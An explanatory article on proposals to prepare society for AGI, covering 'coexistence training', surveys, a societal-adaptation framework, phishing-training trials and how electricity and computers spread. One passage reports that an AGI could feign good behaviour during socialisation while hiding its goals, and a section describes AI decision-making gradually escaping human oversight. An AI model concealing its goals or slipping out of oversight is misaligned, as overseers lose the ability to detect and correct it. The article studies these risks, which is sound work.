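# Coexistence training and social preparation for AGI: proposals and evidence

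## What coexistence training is and who proposes it

Coexistence training means teaching people, often from childhood, the skills and habits they need to live and work alongside highly capable AI. It is one of several proposals for preparing society for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Its supporters want schools, employers and governments to begin before AGI is in everyday use. Some critics think any training will come too late, or that it makes the public carry a burden that belongs to the companies building the systems. Others would rather slow the technology down.

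Part of the disagreement is over whether AGI would be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. If it is, the history of how societies adopted electricity, engines and computers is a fair guide to how long people will have to adjust and what will help them. That history is a weaker guide if AGI can itself do the inventing and reorganising that people did in those cases.

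### What counts as AGI

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted as AGI.

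*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares common definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many make up "most". A much stricter definition requires systems to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, using adapted human psychological tests in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory was among the largest gaps. Newer models have since replaced both.

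Some people in the industry think AGI has already been reached. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter post on education, opts for the term "proto-AGI" and argues that schools should not wait for the question to be resolved, because a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling well before it meets every philosopher's definition of AGI.

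That seems right, and it means that a programme to prepare people "for AGI" has no agreed starting date and no agreed test of whether it prepared them for the right thing. A programme has both when it prepares people for a specific capability, such as AI that can complete any homework assignment unaided or do most of a junior accountant's weekly work.

### The Vivancos essay

The phrase "coexistence training" appears in a January 2026 essay by David Vivancos, chief executive of the Madrid firm MindBigData.com. Vivancos (2026) treats it as a matter of ethics more than of job skills. Vivancos argues that the training "must begin in childhood", in shared learning spaces where children and humanoid AGIs "grow together, each learning through the other". Children would have to extend their theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, to "non-biological consciousness", while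 keeping their own emotional intelligence and moral reasoning. The essay does not specify ages, hours, a syllabus or safeguards, and it cites no studies.

No school could run the humanoid part of coexistence training today. More broadly, the term includes any teaching of skills for life alongside capable AI, and schools and employers can already try some of this.

Vivancos also wants school curricula to include work with AI, pilot communities to try out social arrangements for life after work, and international coordination so that countries that adapt late do not destabilise the rest. He proposes continuing psychological support and "mental gyms" for exercising the mind. In an essay a year earlier, Vivancos (2025) thought it highly probable that AGI would exist by 2035, more likely with a body than without, and expected work to become obsolete. He was already asking for new social models,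 but not for childhood training.

The 2026 demands rest on claims of fact:

- AI will influence most aspects of daily life within ten years, and probably within five.
- Refusing AI is practically impossible, and economic collapse, the loss of talent and security weaknesses will eventually force every holdout to adopt it.
- The gap between early adopters and resisters will widen "geometrically", and latecomers will follow permanently.
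- Work will become obsolete, and people will lose the identity they drew from it.
- People who habitually hand their thinking to AI lose particular skills and also the ability to learn, and their neural pathways physically deteriorate.
- Navigation, social intuition and problem-solving are already beginning to waste away from disuse.
- Communities will fragment once AI solves for each person the problems that neighbours used to solve together.
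- Students whose schooling leaves out work with AI risk graduating "functionally illiterate".
- Uneven adaptation between countries risks catastrophic instability.

These claims differ in how far they can be checked now. Those about lost skills describe the present, so existing studies bear on them directly. The claim that neural pathways physically deteriorate is about the brain, and a drop in test scores would not establish it. The claim that latecomers never catch up can be compared with what happened to countries and firms that came late to earlier technologies. The end of work is a forecast, so it can't be checked directly yet.

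Vivancos wants AI deep in the curriculum but also warns that relying on it destroys the capacity to learn. His solution is collaboration that "stretches rather than replaces human capabilities", which depends almost entirely on how lessons are designed, and he does not describe that design. He also calls resistance to AI an illusion of choice, so he does not discuss slowing the technology as an option. A reader who thinks societies can slow it has less reason to accept his urgency.

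### The Elon University canvassing

Vivancos was answering a question from a research centre at Elon University in the United States. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 technology executives, academics, policy people and others to give their views between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. Of these, 386 answered at least one question and 251 wrote a response to the open-ended one. Some 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. 53% expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient in adjusting to it, while 45% expected them to be "a little" (36%) or "not at all" (9%) resilient.

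Anderson and Rainie call the exercise a non-scientific canvassing of a non-random sample. A pollster who draws names at random can estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole population. Here the centre picked the invitees, roughly nine in ten of them seem not to have replied, and those who did could pass the link to others. People who worry about AI and resilience probably had more reason to spend an hour on the questions than people who don't. The 82% therefore describes only a few hundred respondents and can't be generalised to experts at large.

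The wording also limits the result, because respondents were judging whether AI's role would grow, and someone can expect that while thinking AGI is nowhere near. The headline finding, that the "vast majority" want a coordinated resilience infrastructure, depends on the researchers' reading of the essays, since none of the multiple-choice questions with published results covered it.

Canvassing is good for finding ideas and disagreements. *Existential Literacy*, a chapter by Ueno, Rutledge and colleagues in the same report, shows that people who favor "coexistence" can still disagree about what to teach. The Japanese AI researcher Haruki Ueno wants AI literacy (the knowledge and skills to understand, use and question AI systems) taught from at least middle school, with "humans' successful coexistence with AI" as the focus. But Ueno also wants pupils to learn that people and AI are fundamentally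 different, believes machines cannot have a human-like mind, and denies that today's generative AI leads to AGI. Teachers following Ueno and Vivancos would tell children opposite things about AI.

Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, wants governments to move from requiring restrictions to requiring training in skills such as knowing when to trust, verify or override AI. An anonymous policy researcher in the same chapter is warier of who does the teaching, because AI companies produced most of the public curricula the researcher had reviewed and used them to promote their own products. The researcher wants community groups to do the teaching, alongside stronger regulation.

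### Earlier writing on living with AGI

Writers on AGI proposed new laws and institutions long before they proposed educating the public. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals made up to then and identified five kinds of action for society: do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, merge people with machines, or give up AGI research. Integration is the closest precursor to coexistence training, since its advocates wanted social structures ready to handle AGIs once they existed. Their proposals were mostly legal and economic. Robin Hanson, an economist, wanted AGIs to be law-abiding enough to respect human property. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, proposed using taxes to support people who could not compete with robots for work. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, came closest to proposing education when he argued that a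 society with better values would be more likely to produce AGIs that shared them, but nobody in the survey had a plan for training the public.

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think integration could work alone. Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values in any environment, so society would need a way to enforce good behaviour. Once AGIs hold great power, people and weaker AI could not do this, and only AGIs that reliably share human values could. Integration would therefore depend on first solving the harder problem of building such AGIs. It also requires AI's power to grow slowly enough for people to keep taking part. Property law would not necessarily protect people who had become economically useless. The survey cites the historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, which fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because their work was no longer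 worth the cost of their feed.

One of their objections is that an AGI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave well throughout its socialisation, and could probably hide its goals better than a person. If so, years of good conduct among children in Vivancos's shared classroom would be weak evidence of how the AGI would behave later.

In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa starts from the assumption that people will fail to control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Yamakawa calls for a field of "post-singularity symbiosis" to study how people can survive and keep their values as far as possible in a world where a superintelligence has the dominant influence. In the strand on education, researchers would study how to hand on knowledge, skills and culture, and what would give life a purpose when traditional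 labour may no longer be necessary. These are research questions, and the proposal contains very little that a school could teach in the next few years. Yamakawa grants that the field may not be needed if superintelligence is more than a century away, if humanity halts its development, or if someone finds a way to control it.

By 2026, strategy papers were using the term "coexistence". In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, from the policy institute RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to gain the benefits of AI, humanity needs both an ecosystem of human–AI coexistence in which people keep "meaningful agency" and a global security architecture stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation under the same title, highlights the idea that the United States and China both want to avoid futures that take away their power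 to decide for themselves. A related RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, suggests minimum requirements for human presence in the groups whose agreement settles a decision, in fields such as democratic government and the military. This usefully corrects the training proposals, because good judgement about AI does little for a person who has no part in the decision.

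The most formal treatment is mathematical. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, rejects obedience as the model for relations with AI and proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides gain and institutions keep the arrangement reversible. The quantity to maximise is

$$J = \alpha S + \beta U + \gamma R + \delta D - \lambda C$$

where $S$ is safety, $U$ the benefit each side gives the other, $R$ reversibility, $D$ bounded development and $C$ the risk of conflict. The Greek letters set how much each one counts. In simulations, governed mutualism scored high with almost no domination, while too little or too much governance could produce domination, arrangements that lock in small benefits, or stifled development. These are results about equations. Chakraborty builds governance into the model as a stabilising term, so the finding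 that governance stabilises coexistence is partly an assumption coming back out, and no data on real people enter the simulations.

*Humans Coexist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents* (2025) proposes that machines do more of the adapting. It describes four places, including an exploratory dance class and a messy workshop, where people know things that no large dataset contains and that a robot would have to learn on the spot. Training the public is partly a substitute for designing better machines, so a programme's sponsors should be able to explain why people have to change rather than the machines.

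None of these works tested a programme on anyone. Further arguments for preparing come from AI companies' policy papers and from research on societal adaptation, which means changes in society that reduce the harm from an AI capability already in use, without changing the AI. Evidence on whether training works has to come from studies of classrooms and workplaces, and from history.

### The kinds of evidence

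A randomised trial assigns people to a programme or a comparison group by chance. If a coin toss decides the group for each of 2,000 pupils, the two groups will be very nearly alike in ability, family background and motivation, and in ways nobody measured. Any later difference in results then comes from the programme, apart from a chance error that shrinks as the number of pupils grows. Trials become less reliable when many people drop out of one group, or when comparison pupils learn the lessons from their friends. Trials of AI teaching also become outdated quickly, because each one tests a programme with the AI available that year.

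A matched comparison compares participants with similar people who did not take part. A study of a retraining course might pair each trainee with a worker of the same age, trade and past wage. But the trainees chose to enrol, and if keener workers sign up, some of their later pay rise is due to keenness. Matching cannot remove a difference that nobody recorded. Still, a large and careful matched study can provide better evidence than a small trial that lost half its participants.

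Historical cases are often the only evidence about changes that take a generation and reach a whole country. These cases are few, and many things changed at once in each. We also can't compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that never had the steam engine.

Expert opinion helps most with identifying possibilities that no one has studied, but it is poor at predicting when AGI will arrive. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that specialists disagree widely about the timing, and that forecasters become reliable through quick feedback, which predictions about events decades away don't provide.

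Studies of teaching usually report an effect size in standard deviations, so that readers can compare results from different tests. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{average of trained group} - \text{average of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

Suppose trained pupils average 520 on a test, the others average 500, and the standard deviation is 100. The effect size is the 20-point difference divided by 100, or 0.2. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 to about the 69th. The same lesson tends to show a larger effect on a test written by its designers than on a general exam. It also tends to show a larger effect among pupils who were much alike to begin with,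 because the standard deviation is smaller.

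## Deciding which harms a programme should prevent

An effect size is useful only if someone has decided what the programme should change, and the goal "prepare society for AGI" does not specify which harm to reduce. If a city gave every adult a ten-hour course on AI with only that goal, ten years later the council could measure only how many people had completed it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". It adds that judging any such measure requires analysing the anticipated harm and how it would come about.

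A preparedness score doesn't remove the need to decide which harms to prevent. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's readiness through indicators such as how quickly organisations install security updates and how much the public knows about AI. When they tried the method on Australia, they found it hard to tell whether the results were good enough, because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries. A government could also raise its AI literacy score by running more courses without reducing losses to fraud.

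### From an AI system to the damage

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to get from the vague aim to a specific harm. They divide the route from an AI system to the damage into five steps:

1. Development: someone builds a system with a particular capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability reaches users, for example through a paid service or a free download.
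3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident.
4. Initial harm: the first harmful event happens.
5. Impact: that event leads to further damage, such as deaths or lost income.

Measures aimed at the first two steps change the AI or who has access to it. For example, a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or release it in stages, and a government can slow AI down. Societal adaptation starts at the third step. Bernardi and colleagues compare this division with the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that still happens.

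Adaptation can act at three points. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, and the threat of punishment belongs here because it deters people beforehand. Defence accepts that the harmful use will happen and makes the initial harm less likely or smaller. Remedy limits the damage once the initial harm has happened. The framework has no equations, but for harms that come as separate incidents, simple arithmetic captures it:

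$$\text{expected damage} = N \times p \times L$$

The expected damage is $N \times p \times L$, where $N$ is the number of attempts to cause harm, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ is the average loss when one does. Avoidance lowers $N$, defence lowers $p$, and remedy lowers $L$. Halving any one of the three halves the damage, so a sponsor should start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

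Bernardi and colleagues want societies to assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, put the best ones in place, and measure whether they work, then use the results in the next assessment. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They warn that the process can be slow, as it was with smoking, where societies took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood.

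### A worked example: phishing emails written by AI

Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data, usually by email. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target, which used to take a criminal some time but takes little with AI. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 9,000 people at a large university, which found that AI-written emails posing as internal mail worked as well as those by communications professionals. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI wrote using targets' public social media posts. These scored 75–92% on personalisation, compared with 8.6% for real spear-phishing emails from an industry blocklist.

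Bernardi and colleagues use an arms manufacturer as their example. They suggest most of the responses below but no measures, so the last column lists some possible ones.

| Step | What happens | What society can do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A criminal has AI write a tailored email to each employee | Avoid: make staff contact details harder to collect; prosecute offenders | Attempts per employee per month |
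| Initial harm | An employee gives away a password and the criminal gets into the company's files | Defend: train staff; flag suspicious emails; secure logins; let very few people open sensitive files | Break-ins per 1,000 attempts |
| Impact | The criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign state | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones; discourage experts from working for the buyer | Usable secrets lost per break-in |

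Staff training is only one entry in one cell of this table, but it has the best evidence because employers have sent test phishing emails to their staff for years. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent each employee about one fake phishing email a month, drawn from ten messages. Employees who clicked the link saw an error page if they were in the comparison group, or a lesson if they were in one of the four training groups. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

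Training lowered the click rate on phishing emails by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email had a much larger effect. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. In a comparison that was not randomised, employees who had just completed the general security course the hospital required every year did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

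One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later than those who had left one unfinished, but people who finish a voluntary lesson may be more careful anyway. The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The test emails were standard templates, so AI-written ones could well be harder to spot.

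Other large studies don't provide stronger evidence for the training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested lectures and interactive exercises on 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the result is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as San Diego's. The click rate rose from 7% for easier emails to 15% for harder ones.

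*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) compared training with a technical defence, email warnings, among 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. In three groups of equal size, employees clicked 3,964 times in test emails with no warning, 1,427 times in those with a short warning and 1,289 times in those with a detailed one. A voluntary training page increased clicks, from 3,087 among employees not assigned to it to 3,593 among those who were. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

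The difference matters because a criminal may need only one employee to respond. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, as in San Diego, reduces that only to 82%. Lowering it by two thirds, roughly what the warnings achieved, reduces it to 49%.

Even that overstates how well the warnings would work in practice, because the company put them on its own test emails, whereas a real filter has to identify an email as suspicious first. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites research in which existing filters could not cope with attacks that AI agents had reworded. Defences that still work when nobody notices anything wrong are probably more dependable. Ho and colleagues suggest physical login keys, and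 password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. They did not test either, and they acknowledge that both can be awkward to use.

Employees can still help by reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for doing this. They estimate that if a mass phishing email reached 100 people in a firm of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, the first probably within five minutes. Reporting will work less well if AI writes a different email to each person, because the firm then learns less about the other emails from each report.

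Employers can't learn much of this from their own records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, which an employer could mistake for a sign that the lesson shown after the first click had backfired. Lesson pages that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the part of the gap that clicking itself seemed to cause. That is a reason to test better lessons before relying on them.

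### Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers

Phishing is a convenient example because it has an attacker and a countable event. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a harm with neither. In their scenario, companies, governments and armed forces hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, and nobody intends any harm. As the work becomes too complex for people to check, they use other AI systems to check it. Eventually AI alone makes important decisions on a large scale, and no one can oversee them.

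| Step | What happens | What society can do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Institutions rely on AI for more of their decisions | Avoid: keep AI from deciding alone in high-stakes roles until trials show that it is trustworthy | Share of high-stakes decisions in which AI's recommendation stands unchanged |
| Initial harm | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight | Defend: require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
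| Impact | Bad decisions go uncorrected, and in the worst case people cannot regain control | Remedy: remove harmful AI from its role; share reports of failures | Time to restore a service without AI in a drill |

The initial harm is hard to see because it can happen without anything going wrong at the time. AI may make better decisions than people on average and still make a few disastrous mistakes. Official records may also show that a person approved every decision, even if that person approves whatever the AI recommends. When reviewers rarely change the AI's recommendations, the recommendations may be good or the reviewers may have stopped checking them. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors can distinguish these cases, provided the errors resemble the mistakes the AI would really make.

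If a hospital or power grid depends on an AI system, shutting it down in an emergency may hurt people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore treats preparing for the harm from emergency restrictions and shutdowns as a separate task. For a hospital, that could mean keeping enough staff who can do the work by hand. This aim is more specific than teaching staff about AI, and the hospital can test it with a drill.

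### Who should do the adapting

The hospital system in San Diego tells its employees to "Be a Human Firewall". Critics of adaptation object to such demands because they require ordinary people to become more vigilant when someone else builds or misuses a technology. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the objection that talk of resilience makes technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to people further down the line. They also note that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to argue against regulation.

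Bernardi and colleagues reply that controlling the AI itself works less well as more people become able to build it. They cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers release models without safeguards, users can remove or bypass the safeguards on others, and people can steal models. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model blocked from discussing viruses is less useful to medical students.

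This is a convincing case for some adaptation, but it doesn't settle who should do it or pay for it. Most of the defences in the phishing table are jobs for an employer or an email provider, and the evidence favours those defences over staff training. The case is also weaker for the most advanced systems, which only a few companies can build at first. Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on whichever systems are most advanced at the time may stay workable, and they recommend staged release to give everyone else time to adapt.

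Simons and colleagues would hold companies that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks) accountable for their part. An assessor could check whether a company gives customers tools to spot failures, helps them recover, limits use in critical fields and publishes what went wrong. They tried their method on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents show what a company promises better than they show what happens to its customers, so an assessor would also need records of actual failures.

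### Four questions to answer first

No list of harms will be complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to prepare for unknown incidents, and Simons and colleagues value resilience partly because it doesn't depend on listing every failure in advance. Backups and spare capacity help with many kinds of trouble, and an organisation can test them with a surprise drill. For anything more specific, including a course for the public, a sponsor should be able to answer these questions before spending money:

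1. Whose harm is it? Name the people who would suffer it, and check whether they are also the ones doing the extra work.
2. By what route does it come? Write down the use, the initial harm and the impact, and mark the point where the programme acts. Then ask whether something else would work better at that point.
3. By when? Compare the date when the harm is likely with the time the programme needs. Lessons for six-year-olds won't reduce fraud against pensioners next year.
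4. Measured how? Choose the outcome and the comparison group before starting, and decide how small an effect would be reason to stop.

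## How long earlier technologies took to absorb, and who paid

Predictions of when a harm will arrive, and whether a programme can be ready by then, have to rest partly on evidence from earlier technologies. Economic historians have measured how long several of these took to spread and, in some cases, what happened to the people whose work they changed. They have less evidence on whether preparation helped, because hardly anyone prepared for a particular technology.

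### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American factories probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. Electric motors took almost four decades to provide half of the factories' power. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). The figures below come from David's later restatement in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

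| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Before electric motors, according to Devine, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel that turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

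At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. One motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so they could run one department without the others. Finally they put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, and got rid of the shafts. They could then place the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings.

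Energy savings were a small part of the benefit. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. Manufacturers who switched to unit drive often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from people pleased enough with electricity to talk about it at engineers' meetings, so the average gain was probably smaller. Still, gains of this kind explain why the big benefits had to wait until owners redesigned their factories.

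The national figures fit this account. In data that Devine reproduces, output per hour of labour in US manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, then by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital fell by half over the forty years to 1919, then rose by about half over the next decade.

Owners had good reasons to wait. David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. The price of electricity also fell slowly at first. According to David, it fell in real terms by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

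Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested such explanations on individual factories in North Carolina. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that ran on steam were more likely to switch than those that ran on water, whose owners had invested more in their old equipment. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Mills near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet reach further.

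Damron also compared the same mills before and after they electrified, which controls for lasting differences between mills. It does not control for other changes made in the same year, such as those a new manager might make while also buying motors. With that reservation, electrification raised both output and productivity.

Workers in the electrified factories earned more on average, but the best-paid gained more than the lowest-paid, and labour's share of the value of output fell. Much of the labour that owners saved was unskilled. Damron cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, and a factory laid out in the order of the work needed less of this handling. People outside industry waited longer for any benefit. In 1930, when electricity supplied almost 80% of factory power, only 10% of American farms had it.

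It is uncertain how much of the 1920s surge came from electricity. David and Wright report that manufacturing's total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades below 1%. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. But these industries had more in common than electricity. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Investment was also booming, so firms were building new factories anyway. Studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

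### How long technologies took to reach other countries

The United States was one of the first countries to electrify. For the rest of the world, economists estimate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and reports an average lag of 45 years. An earlier version of the paper reported an average of 47 years and a median of 35. The average is higher because a few lags were very long.

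Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of its later growth. In simplified form, the curve they fit is

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the amount in use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag. The other letters set the height and slope of the curve. The logarithm on the right rises quickly at first and then flattens out. It goes up by 0.69 between the first and second years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore points to a recent arrival.

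This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. It gives 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of them, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention.

The lag also covers only the time before a technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the arrival date from how heavily a country then uses the technology. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, apply the same distinction to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years, and once a technology has arrived, developing countries use it about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. AI could therefore reach a developing country without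 a long delay and still be used only about half as intensively as in advanced countries.

Newer technologies seem to spread faster. In Comin and Hobijn's data, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country was on average 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented, and the trend began long before computers. Fink and colleagues estimate average lags of 119 years for steam and motor ships, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

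There are several reasons not to extend that trend to the next technology. 4G launched in 2009, so data that end in 2023 cannot show a forty-year lag for it, and countries that have yet to adopt it add no long lags to the average. Fink and colleagues also count 4G from its commercial launch but solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954, which partly explains solar's 56-year lag. For mobile networks, they count everyone within range of a signal, including people without a phone. Some of the acceleration is probably real, since personal computers and the internet also spread quickly, but its size depends a good deal on these measurement choices.

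Some countries that adopted earlier technologies late have caught up, which bears on the claim in David Vivancos's essay on coexistence training that countries which adopt AI late will follow permanently. Japan adopted steamships decades after the leading countries, and in 1870 its income per person was 42% of the average for today's OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries. It adopted twentieth-century technologies about as fast as the United States, and by 1980 its income per person was 26% above that average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but adopted later ones about as fast as the OECD countries did. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that countries have converged three times faster on technologies developed since 1925 than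 on older ones.

Adopting technologies late still made countries poorer. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in their incomes. Many places have also stayed behind, and Latin American countries went from adopting faster than average before 1950 to slower than average afterwards. The record contradicts the claim that latecomers fall behind "permanently", but it doesn't show that every latecomer will catch up.

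### Investment that the statistics miss

Computers, like the electric motor, seemed slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966, but David reports that it then almost stopped growing until 1989.

David's explanation was that it was too early to expect much from computers. In the late 1980s, their share of the economy's equipment was about the same as electric motors' share of factory power around 1900. Firms were also using computers somewhat as the Taftville mill had used its motor. Many personal computers served as terminals for an old mainframe, and offices bought word processors without changing who did what. Productivity growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s but slowed again after about 2004, so computers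 gave a shorter boost than electricity had.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that national accounts mismeasure productivity when firms adopt a general-purpose technology. Workers spend a lot of time on training, redesigning jobs and rewriting procedures. That work builds something valuable, but the accounts mostly leave it out. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first, then rises faster than actual productivity, tracing a J-shaped curve.

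Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. Each year's reorganisation is worth ten units, the goods they would otherwise have made, and adds three units to annual output from the following year on.

| Year | Goods produced (measured) | Reorganisation (unmeasured) | Full output | Growth in measured output | Growth in full output |
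|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 93 | 10 | 103 | +3% | +3% |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 106 | +14% | +3% |

The number of workers never changes, and full output grows slowly without ever falling. But a statistician who counts only goods sees productivity collapse in year 1 and boom in year 3. The six extra units in year 3 are the return on twenty units of earlier work that nobody counted.

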